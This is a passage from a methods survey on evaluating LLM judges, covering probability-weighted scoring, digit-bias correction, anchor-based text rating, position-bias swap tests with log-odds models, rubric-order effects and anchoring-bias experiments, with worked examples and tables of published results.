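| Judge | Written score | G-Eval-style average | TrustJudge | Sets of five, usual rule | Sets of five, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
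| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

G-Eval, an earlier method, also averages scores weighted by their probabilities, but doesn't make those probabilities add up to 1. It achieved between 74% and 95% of TrustJudge's improvement in the score columns, so most of that improvement comes from averaging.

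Some of the improvement may also come from how the paper defines inconsistency. Whole-number scores often tie, and the paper counts a tie as an error whenever the comparison has a winner. Even breaking ties at random would lower the measured inconsistency, provided the comparison had a winner in more than two-thirds of the tied cases.

The improvement in comparisons is more convincing because accuracy also rose. GPT-4o matched the reference verdict in 81.5% of comparisons, up from 78.7%. Wang, Zhang and Choi found a similar benefit from combining the two orders before choosing a winner. When Llama-3.1-8B could also declare a tie, combining the orders first raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

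Wang, Song and colleagues also tested a small reasoning model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Its scores disagreed with its comparisons in 58.8% of cases, about twice the rate of the ordinary version, and TrustJudge reduced this only to 49.3%. They suggest that training on mathematics may have damaged the model's ability to judge, but results from one small model aren't enough to confirm this.

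### Correcting for favourite numbers

Averaging doesn't remove a model's preference for particular digits, because the preference is already in the probabilities. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, try to measure the preference separately and subtract it. They ask the model for a random whole number within the range of the scale, using ten differently worded prompts, and average the probability of each number. If the model had no preference, every number would have the same probability, U. The correction for each number y is the gap between this and the measured probability, on a logarithmic scale:

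B(y) = ln U − ln P_random(y)

When the model rates a text, they add the correction to the logit ℓ(y) of each number before applying the softmax:

P_corrected(y) = softmax(ℓ(y) + λ B(y))

The strength λ runs from 0.1 to 1, and they choose the value that works best on a sample with human scores.

Suppose a model asked for a random number from 1 to 5 picks 4 with probability 0.40 and each other number with probability 0.15. An even spread would be 0.20 each. The correction is ln(0.20/0.40) = −0.69 for 4 and ln(0.20/0.15) = +0.29 for the others. If the model then rates an essay 4 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, full correction (λ = 1) changes these probabilities to 0.36 and 0.64. The expected score falls from 3.60 to 3.36.

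Asato and colleagues tested five small open models on four tasks. When picking numbers at random, Llama and Prometheus tended to choose the highest ones, Gemma the two ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral the number 1. The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100. Contextual calibration, an older correction, measures the bias by giving the model an empty input such as "N/A".

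| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Random numbers | Random numbers after task instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of answers | 13.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Similarity of sentences | 61.9 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 56.3 | 62.8 | 58.1 | 61.7 |

The random-number method usually worked better than no correction, but contextual calibration did better on two of the four tasks. The largest average gain, on sentence similarity, came mostly from Llama, whose correlation rose from 7 to 47. The average for the other four models rose by about 2 points.

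There are good reasons to doubt the method's assumption that a model prefers the same numbers when it rates a text as when it picks a number at random. The measured preference changed significantly when Asato and colleagues put the task instructions before the request for a random number. If the preference depends on the instructions, it may well depend on the text too. In the helpfulness task, most of the models gave most answers a 3 but rarely picked 3 at random, so the correction made 3 even more likely. Asking for a random number may also lead a model to pick numbers that look random, a tendency that has little to do with rating.

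Choosing λ is also difficult because it requires human scores, and the best value doesn't always carry over to new texts. When Asato and colleagues allowed values up to 10, the correlation for summaries with task instructions fell from 38.0 to 31.4, below the result with no correction.

### Answering in words

Another way to avoid odd patterns in numerical answers is not to ask for a number. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash play consumers and rate how likely they were to buy a product, on a Likert scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The models mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas real consumers mostly chose 4 or 5.

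In their alternative, semantic similarity rating, the model answers in a sentence or two. An embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists, then compares the answer with five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale. The comparison gives a cosine similarity γ for each anchor, which is higher when the meanings are closer. Anchors about buying a product all resemble each other, so the similarities lie close together. Maier and colleagues subtract the smallest one and divide by the total:

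p(r) = (γᵣ − γ_min) / Σₖ (γₖ − γ_min)

For example, similarities of 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.80 become probabilities of 0, 0.12, 0.24, 0.35 and 0.29, with an expected score of 3.82. The least similar point always gets a probability of zero.

They compared the results with 57 surveys on personal care products, with 9,300 participants in total. *Ranking agreement* is the correlation between the models' and people's average ratings of the products, divided by the correlation between two random halves of the human sample. *Distribution similarity* measures how closely the spread of the models' ratings over the scale matches that of people's ratings, where 1 means they are identical. Each cell of the table gives both measures.

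| Model and product description | Written rating | Text rated by the same model | Text matched to anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, image | 82% / 0.26 | 85% / 0.72 | 90% / 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 90% / 0.36 | 69% / 0.64 | 83% / 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, image | 80% / 0.39 | 92% / 0.59 | 91% / 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text only | 68% / 0.45 | 74% / 0.62 | 73% / 0.80 |

Matching text to anchors gave the most realistic distribution in all four rows, but the best ranking in only one. A realistic distribution was fairly easy to achieve because people's average ratings hardly differed between products. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the images but no details about the consumer it was playing, distribution similarity rose to 0.91 while ranking agreement fell to 16%.

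Maier and colleagues, who work at PyMC Labs and the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive, tuned the anchors by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on new ones. They did not test expected scores from token probabilities, which might have fixed part of the problem with less work.

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) tested whether similarity matching also scores individual texts correctly. The wording of the anchors had the largest effect. In a pilot with 17 texts, replacing stiff survey phrases such as "I am very dissatisfied" with everyday language raised the share of exact matches from 53% to 82%. On a larger set of 69 texts, the method matched the exact rating for 65% to 67% of texts and came within one point for 91%. A different embedding model raised exact matches to 77%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 got 87% right when it rated the same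 texts directly. All the texts were hand-written examples with intended ratings, not answers from real surveys.

The paper's main argument for similarity matching is independence, since a model that rates its own text is marking its own work. To test this, Vera Pichardo had Claude write 345 answers with intended ratings and then rate them. The errors in its ratings had a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.87 for similarity matching, and the paper treats this "compression" as a form of bias. But Claude's errors were also smaller, averaging 0.27 points compared with 0.61 for similarity matching. Claude rated the texts too low by 0.23 points on average, whereas similarity matching was nearly unbiased. GPT-4o showed almost the same pattern when it rated Claude's texts, so self-rating can't be the main cause.

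### Which method to use

The expected score is usually the best choice for a short scale with single-token scores, if the provider reports token probabilities and the model can do the task without reasoning first. It takes no more compute than a single written number and gives different scores to many texts that would otherwise tie.

It is better to average the numbers from several complete runs when the model always reasons, when the answer is a dollar amount, or when token probabilities aren't available. A single written number is enough for coarse sorting, such as separating plainly abusive comments from harmless ones, but not for ranking texts of similar quality.

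Matching text to anchors makes most sense in simulated surveys, where the written answers are useful in themselves and a realistic spread of ratings matters. The researcher should test the anchors on human data that were not used to write them. For scoring individual texts, asking a language model for the rating was more accurate than anchor matching in Vera Pichardo's tests.

A correction for favourite numbers is worth using only if it brings the ratings closer to human scores on texts that the researcher did not use to set its strength.

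## Testing whether the order of options changes the answer

Averaging several answers can't remove an influence that pushes them all in the same direction. When a model compares two options, one such influence can be position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of where it appears, whatever it contains. Researchers look for it with a swap test, asking for the same comparison twice and reversing the order of the options the second time. A model that picks option A when A comes first should pick A again when A comes second.

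### How to measure the effect of order

The simplest measure is the inconsistency rate, the share of pairs for which the verdict changes after the swap. But a model that samples its answers will sometimes change its verdict even when the order stays the same. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore also send the original question twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the inconsistency rate. They call the difference the excess.

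Another measure is how often the model picks the option shown first. If every pair is shown in both orders and position has no effect, this share should be 50%. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, calculate it only for inconsistent pairs, where the model picked the first position both times or the second position both times. Random changes would produce both patterns equally often, so a share close to 0% or 100% is evidence of position bias.

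If the researcher knows the choice probabilities, or can estimate them from repeated draws, log-odds separate the model's preference from the effect of position. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a position term to the logit choice rule, which they apply to 21 judges:

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) = d + b

ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) = d − b

The probability that the model chooses option A is p₁ when A comes first and p₂ when A comes second. The preference for A over B is d, and the position effect is b, which is positive if the model favours the first position. Half the sum of the log-odds of p₁ and p₂ gives d, and half their difference (first minus second) gives b.

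Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.90 when A is first and 0.40 when A is second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. The preference is their average, 0.90, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71, and the position effect is half their difference, 1.30. The table shows the average values of the other measures if the researcher drew one answer in each order.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
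|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 | 58% |
| Changes on plain repetition, average of both orders | (2 × 0.90 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.40 × 0.60) / 2 | 33% |
| Excess | 58 − 33 | 25 points |
| First position, all answers | (0.90 + 0.60) / 2 | 75% |
| First position, inconsistent pairs | 0.54 / 0.58 | 93% |

More than half of the inconsistency in this example would occur without any swap.

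Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.65 instead of 0.71. With two possible answers, the average always favours the same option as d does, so it is good enough for identifying the preferred option. But it understates the strength of the preference, and the error grows with the position effect. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate preferences from the log-odds instead.

If a researcher has data for each pair in only one order, the position effect, b, may still be recoverable if the comparisons form a loop. Suppose A appeared before B, B before C, and A before C. Adding the log-odds of A over B to those of B over C, and subtracting those of A over C, cancels the preferences and leaves b. This requires the position effect to be the same for every pair. It fails if a new system's answer always came first and the old system's second, because a better new system and a bias toward the first position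 would produce the same data.

### What recent studies found

Four recent studies give very different impressions of how serious the problem is. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested three models on 1,120 pairs of answers to ordinary user questions. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, showed eight models two copies of the same answer with the same advertisement in different places. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, used creative writing that averaged about 3,500 tokens and medical reviews that averaged about 4,800. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff used 439 pairs of answers from public collections of preference data.

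| Study | Judges | What counts as a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Any verdict that doesn't reverse with the order, including a change to or from a tie | 76.2%, 44.4%, 25.3% |
| Ai and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same | 31.4% on average, 24.4% for the best judge |
| Chen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 | Picking the same position in both orders | 10.6% to 78.7% for creative writing, 21.1% to 55.6% for medical reviews |
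| Lukassen and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B, GPT-6.1 Sol | Changes beyond those on plain repetition | At most 6 points |

GPT-5.2 had the highest rate on the medical reviews, 55.6%, and 46.0% on creative writing. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, by contrast, none of the five 2026 models in the table showed a position bias. Two models from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had excesses of 37 and 21 points, respectively.

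Lukassen and colleagues report a position bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 points, so a small effect may remain where they find "no position bias". Their figures also leave out random changes, which the other studies include. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, changed 9.3% of its verdicts when asked the same question again. Adding an excess of up to 6 points to these random changes, its ordinary inconsistency rate could be as high as 15%. That is still well below the 31% average for advertisements, so the choice of measure explains only part of the gap.

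### Why the results differ

How often the order changes the answer probably depends most on how close the options are. Suppose a judge always gives its most probable answer and has a position effect of 1.30. Swapping the options changes its answer on every pair for which its preference is weaker than 1.30 in either direction, and on no others. The same judge could therefore be inconsistent on 5% of the pairs in one test and 50% in another, only because the second test has more close pairs.

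Brocai and Becker tested this with six small models, which compared 200 school texts for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality. The researchers sorted the pairs by the gap between the two texts' human ratings. The middle columns of the table give the inconsistency rates for the school texts, and the last two give how often the model picked the text shown first on inconsistent pairs.

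| Judge | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter | First position, school texts | First position, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 28% | 10% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 4% | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 30% | 8% | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 27% | 3% | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 4% | 99% | 86% |

Every judge was far less consistent on close pairs. Feng and colleagues found the same with 13 models, whose inconsistency roughly tripled when all the answers came from one model rather than from six models of very different ability. Human evaluators also contradicted themselves on up to 33% of hard pairs.

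The advertising pairs are similar by design, since they differ only in where the advertisement appears. The pairs in the October 2026 comparison were easier to tell apart, and the five 2026 judges chose the reference answer in 72% to 80% of cases. On long texts, the judges agreed with the human preference in only 51% to 64% of cases for creative writing and 41% to 57% for medical reviews. This suggests that they could hardly tell which text was better, but inconsistency also contributed to the low accuracy, because Chen and colleagues averaged accuracy over both orders and so counted a pair as half right when the judge picked the same position twice.

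Longer texts could be harder to judge, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell with length for some kinds of text, but not for creative writing or medical reviews. They did not report how inconsistency changed with length.

Smaller models are often more sensitive to order. Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on 78% of all pairs of school texts, compared with 24% for the 12B version. Reusens and colleagues also found order bias in small models' choices between hotels. But size isn't the only factor, since GPT-5.4 mini was no more consistent overall than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, and GPT-5.2 did poorly on long texts.

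Allowing ties can affect the rate in either direction. A model can call a close pair equal in both orders, which is consistent, but it can also change from a win to a tie. Ai and colleagues use a choice model that covers both cases. When A comes first, the outcomes have these weights, and dividing each by their total gives its probability:

A wins: e^(d + b)  Tie: ν e^((d + b)/2)  B wins: 1

The parameter ν sets how readily the judge declares a tie. When A comes second, d − b replaces d + b. With d = 0.90, b = 1.30 and ν = 2, the weights for A, a tie and B are 9.0, 6.0 and 1 when A comes first, so A is the most probable verdict. When A comes second, the weights are 0.7, 1.6 and 1, so a tie is the most probable verdict. This would count as a change in the studies of advertising and of user questions, but not in the study of long texts.

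The rates also combine position bias with different amounts of random inconsistency. Ai and colleagues ran each order once, so their 31% includes changes that would have happened even if the order had stayed the same. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which should make random changes rarer, so position probably accounts for most of their inconsistency. Brocai and Becker's results also point mostly to bias, since for most judges nearly all inconsistent verdicts favoured one position. But four of the six judges favoured the first position for school texts and the second for essays. Position bias may therefore reverse between tasks, and a correction based on one task could increase the bias on another.

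How a model answers may also affect its sensitivity to order. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. All eight had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24 points, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8 27B, which showed no such bias as an ordinary judge. The difference may arise because the ordinary judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict, but the decision models also differ in their training and in the form of the request, so the cause is unknown. Reasoning doesn't always help, since turning on Qwen3 32B's thinking mode raised its inconsistency on medical reviews from 21.1% to 37.8%.

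No study has tested the newest judges on the advertising or long-text pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from better models and how much from easier pairs. Recent large models appear to have only a small position effect on ordinary pairs of answers, but even a small effect can decide the answer when someone asks about two nearly equal policies.

### Order within a rating question

A model that rates a single text can still show position bias if the prompt includes a rubric, because a rubric that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means is a kind of multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of these descriptions affects the score.

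Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues used balanced rotation, which places each score equally often in each position. For a three-point scale, the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 are enough. For a five-point scale, they used five rotations of the usual order and five of the reverse order. If position had no effect, a judge would pick each position 20% of the time across the ten orders, however generous or strict it was.

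Six open models rated stories, summaries and chat answers. On the summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last option in the list 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS 20B favoured the first option, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS 120B was close to even. Telling the models to ignore the order reduced the bias by only 1%. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

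When one prompt asks for several ratings, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, their order also affects the scores. Moving a criterion from its least to its most favourable place in the list typically raised its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale, and at most by 0.8 points. Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt avoids this problem but costs more.

In 8 of 12 combinations of judge and data set, averaging scores over ten balanced orders brought them closer to human ratings than using the standard order ten times. Ten random orders worked about as well as ten balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave about 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%, so a researcher rarely needs all ten.

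Xu and colleagues also had the judges rate four competing answers to each question. The top-rated answer changed on 15% to 41% of questions when they replaced the standard order with the balanced average. They attribute these changes to the order of the rubric, but some may come from ties. Averaging over different orders can break ties that remain after ten nearly identical repeats at temperature zero. GPT-OSS 120B had almost no preference for any position, but its top choice changed on 21% to 38% of questions. Breaking ties may also explain part of the improved agreement with human ratings. Varying the order is still useful, but these results don't show how much of the benefit comes from removing position bias.

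### When averaging both orders hides the problem

Averaging over both orders stops position from favouring either option, but it can make a biased model look indifferent. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas that no rule could settle, such as trade-offs at work. The models had to answer with a single letter, 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. The options swapped labels between the two orders, so it had chosen each one 20 times, an average of 50%.

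The table shows four patterns of answers. The first two have the same average but opposite explanations.

| Chooses A when first | Chooses A when second | Average | Preference (d) | Position effect (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Unknown | Too large to measure |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 3.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

In the third row, the model appears indifferent when the probabilities are averaged, but averaging the log-odds gives a preference of 0.71, or a probability of 0.67. Detecting this preference requires accurate probabilities. With only 20 draws in each order, the model might well choose A all 20 times when it comes first and never when it comes second, and the preference could not then be estimated.

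Won and colleagues call this pattern a position lock, and count a dilemma as locked if the model's most frequent letter is the same in both orders. An indifferent model will sometimes meet this definition by chance. In 20 random answers, each of the two letters has a majority 41.2% of the time, and the other 17.6% are ties. The chance of the same letter having a majority in both orders is therefore 2 × 0.412² = 0.34, or about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 11, both more than chance would easily explain. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9, which could be chance.

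The number of locked dilemmas also depended on how Won and colleagues accessed the model. They measured commitment with an index that is 0 if every average is 50% and 1 if the model always chooses the same option on each dilemma:

Concentration = average of 2 × |P − 0.5|

| Model | Access | Locked dilemmas | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Subscription command-line tool | 61% | 0.34 |
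| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct connection (API) | 39% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | API with reasoning enabled | 22% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Subscription command-line tool | 50% | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | API | 28% | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | API with reasoning enabled | 17% | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Agent program with a tight token budget | 100% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | API with reasoning enabled | 22% | 0.63 |

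Claude Opus 4.8's views on these dilemmas appeared about twice as strong through the API as through the command-line tool. Someone who used only the command-line tool might have concluded that the model had no strong views on them.

Won and colleagues suggest that some ways of accessing a model cause the lock by suppressing its reasoning. This is plausible for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which needs room to reason before it can answer. The explanation fits Claude Opus 4.8 less well. Reasoning was off for both the command-line tool and the plain API, yet most of the rise in concentration occurred between those two. Even with reasoning enabled at maximum effort, the model reasoned before only 17.6% of its answers.

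Another possible cause is the hidden instructions that a program adds to each request. When Won and colleagues added typical instructions to the API requests, Claude Opus 4.8's choice probabilities moved by 0.17 on average, and it no longer refused to answer, whereas without them it had refused about a tenth of requests. But its answers still did not match those it gave through the command-line tool, so the added instructions are at most part of the explanation.

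The higher concentration figures come from answers that depended more on the options and less on the letters, but they may not reflect the models' true views, since another prompt or language might change them again. Restricting the analysis to unlocked dilemmas doesn't solve this. Claude Opus 4.8 had a concentration of 0.62 on the 7 dilemmas where it wasn't locked, but those may be the ones where its preferences were strongest.

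### Which checks to run and what to do with inconsistent pairs

A researcher should run the comparisons in both orders and repeat at least a sample of them in the same order, using the same model version, prompt, reasoning setting and means of access as in the main study. If 24% of verdicts change when the order is swapped and 9% change when the order stays the same, order has a clear effect, and the share of first-position picks among the inconsistent pairs shows its direction. If the figures are 24% and 22%, most of the inconsistency is random, and more draws will reduce it.

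Whenever an average is near 50%, researchers should check whether the model kept choosing the same letter or position regardless of which option was there. They should report the share of these "locked" questions next to the average, along with the share expected by chance. A locked question gives no usable information about the preference, so it should be recorded as missing, not as evidence that the two options are equally valuable.

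What to do with the other inconsistent pairs depends on the purpose:

- *Ranking many items.* Counting an inconsistent pair as half a win for each side usually works well, because each item also has many other comparisons. In the tests by Brocai and Becker, Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on 78% of pairs of school texts and GPT-5.4 nano on only 22%, but their rankings matched the human ranking about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Inconsistency on pairs that people rate far apart is more worrying, because it was a much better predictor of a poor ranking.
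- *Making a single decision.* If a model recommends one policy in one order and its rival in the other, it has not given a usable recommendation. More draws can show whether there is a weak preference underneath. If it remains weak, other evidence should decide.
- *Estimating the strength of a preference.* The researcher should keep the answers from both orders and estimate the position effect together with the preferences, as in the log-odds formula.

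Deleting inconsistent pairs is rarely a good idea, because the remaining pairs are mostly easy ones. The model will then look more accurate, and its preferences will look stronger, than on the full set.

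## Testing whether irrelevant numbers pull the answer

People's answers are often pulled toward a number that has nothing to do with the question. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the number the anchor. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known demonstration, in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

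The anchoring index measures the pull as a share of the distance between two anchors:

Anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. The wheel study gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. Suppose a model is asked to value a river clean-up, and the prompt mentions a bus numbered 100 or 500. If the median answers are $220 and $340, the index is (340 − 220) / (500 − 100) = 0.30. Studies of people typically find values between 0.4 and 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025).

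### When a number is information

Researchers present anchors in two ways. Some ask the model to compare before it estimates, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. Others include a number in the prompt without asking about it, such as by putting the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican.

The comparison question adds a second influence on the estimate, because the model's answer to it stays in the conversation. If the model has answered that the quantity is higher than 2,500, an estimate of 2,000 would contradict that answer. Part of the measured pull may therefore come from the model staying consistent with its earlier answer.

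A more basic difficulty is that a number in a prompt may be informative. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords may have a reason for choosing that figure, and a weather forecaster's prediction is good evidence about tomorrow's temperature. It can be reasonable for a model to move its answer toward such a number, especially if it has little other information about the question. A test of anchoring therefore needs anchors that are described in the prompt as random.

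The test also needs a control prompt without an anchor. The table shows invented median answers to the river question, with the same random numbers, 100 and 500, as anchors.

| No number | After 100 | After 500 | Index | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $280 | $275 | $285 | 0.03 | Almost no effect |
| $280 | $220 | $340 | 0.30 | A moderate pull in both directions |
| $280 | $110 | $490 | 0.95 | The model nearly copies the number |
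| $280 | $200 | $205 | 0.01 | Either number lowers the answer by over a quarter |

Without the control, the last row would look as harmless as the first.

Finally, the model should not have learned the answers in training. A model that has memorized the number of fjords will give that number whatever the anchor is, and a model trained on descriptions of the wheel study may reproduce its results. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, therefore ran the original question about African countries only as a check and left it out of the rankings.

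Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separated the effect of informative numbers from that of irrelevant ones by using the same numbers in two prompts. One prompt attributed them to an unrelated random-number generator and the other to a reliable reference source. The anchors were 1.5 times the true answer and the true answer divided by 1.5. Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, so that a given percentage change counts equally for small and large quantities. In the bus example, this gives ln(340/220) / ln(500/100) = 0.27 instead of 0.30. The index for the reliable source minus the index for the random-number generator measures how far a model distinguishes between the two sources.

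Avoiding known answers was difficult. Thirty of Jhang's 50 main questions came from the set that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. In a preliminary screening, GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash knew too many of the answers, so Jhang dropped the anchoring tests planned for those models. A low index on old factual questions may therefore show only that a newer model knows more facts.

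### How strongly numbers pull

Huang and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to draft questions that people then checked and filtered. They kept 60 questions with a comparison step and 40 with an unrelated number. They asked 11 models each question 100 times per condition. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low groups differed significantly and the index exceeded 0.4. The table shows six of the models.

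| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

Larger models were generally less affected by anchors, especially by unrelated numbers. But the measures probably overstate anchoring. When an answer moved away from the anchor, the index was negative, but Huang and colleagues used its absolute value, so these movements also raised the average. For unrelated numbers, they measured only the size of the change from the control answer, regardless of direction, which includes random variation between runs.

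Valencia-Clavijo measured the effect on the probabilities of answers instead of on written answers. The study asked six small open models, including GPT-2, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B, about groups of countries in the United Nations, such as the share that are Asian. For each prompt, it calculated the expected score over every whole-number answer from 0% to 100%, which can show a pull even if the most likely answer stays the same. To guard against memorised numbers, Valencia-Clavijo also replaced the anchors 10 and 65 with pairs that have the same gap, such as 15 and 70 or 35 and 90. The high anchor usually raised the expected score, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. Because all six models are old and small, their ranking is less useful today than the method.

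*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) reports the most tightly controlled of these experiments, which adapted 100 estimation questions into multiple choice with nine possible values. A sentence about a slot machine contained the low anchor, the high anchor or, in the control, a string of X's with the same number of tokens. The table shows how far the expected answer moved from the control, as a share of the range of options. Adding the sizes of the two shifts gives a figure roughly comparable to the anchoring index.

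| Model | Low anchor | High anchor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 | +0.134 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 | +0.042 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 | 0.09 |

For a question with a correct answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49, a shift of 0.202 is about 7 days. This pull can't come from sensibly treating the slot machine as a source of information about the question. However, both anchors were always among the nine options, which may have made them easier to pick than they would be in an open question.

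### What happens inside the model

Owusu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network responsible for the effect. To measure the effect, they subtracted the logit of the option that matches the anchor from the logit of the correct option. For Qwen2.5-7B, the low anchor reduced this difference by 1.28 on average. A reduction of that size multiplies the odds of the anchor option against the correct one by about 3.6 (e^1.28).

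They then ran the control prompt but replaced most of the network's internal activity with the activity recorded for the anchored prompt. If the few connections they left alone are the ones that matter, the gap should stay close to its control value. They repeated this with increasingly large selections and summarised the results in a score that is higher when a smaller selection is enough. Selecting individual connections gave scores of 0.92 to 0.97 with the best method, compared with 0.36 to 0.71 for selecting whole components. So the effect seems to travel along particular pathways, and there may be no single "biased" component to switch off. Within each model, low and high anchors acted through much the same pathways.

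Owusu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but remain susceptible when they are not, whether or not their answers are accurate. The softmax formula suggests one reason. If an anchor lowers the log-odds of an answer by 1, a probability of 50% falls to 27%, but a probability of 99% falls only to 97%. Anchors may therefore be a bigger problem for values and ratings than for facts, since a model often finds several answers almost equally likely when a question has no known answer.

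### Whether stronger models and reasoning help

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 questions from a prediction game, 30 times per condition, and concluded that the stronger models were biased more consistently. This appears to contradict the finding that larger models are less anchored, but it concerns the consistency of the effect rather than its size. Of 162 comparisons between the two anchors, only 11 went in the wrong direction, and 9 of those came from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's answers varied more from run to run, and on many questions they also moved further than GPT-4's. The average index for GPT-4 was about 0.45, below the 0.61 that an earlier study had found for people on the same questions.

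Most of these anchors were informative, too. Some were facts, such as last Tuesday's lowest and highest share price, and others were forecasts by a named predictor. The models followed the forecasts closely. When the two forecasts for one question were 16 units apart, GPT-4o's average answers were 15.3 units apart. A model guessing a future temperature or price can hardly do better than rely on a forecast, so this result is weak evidence of bias.

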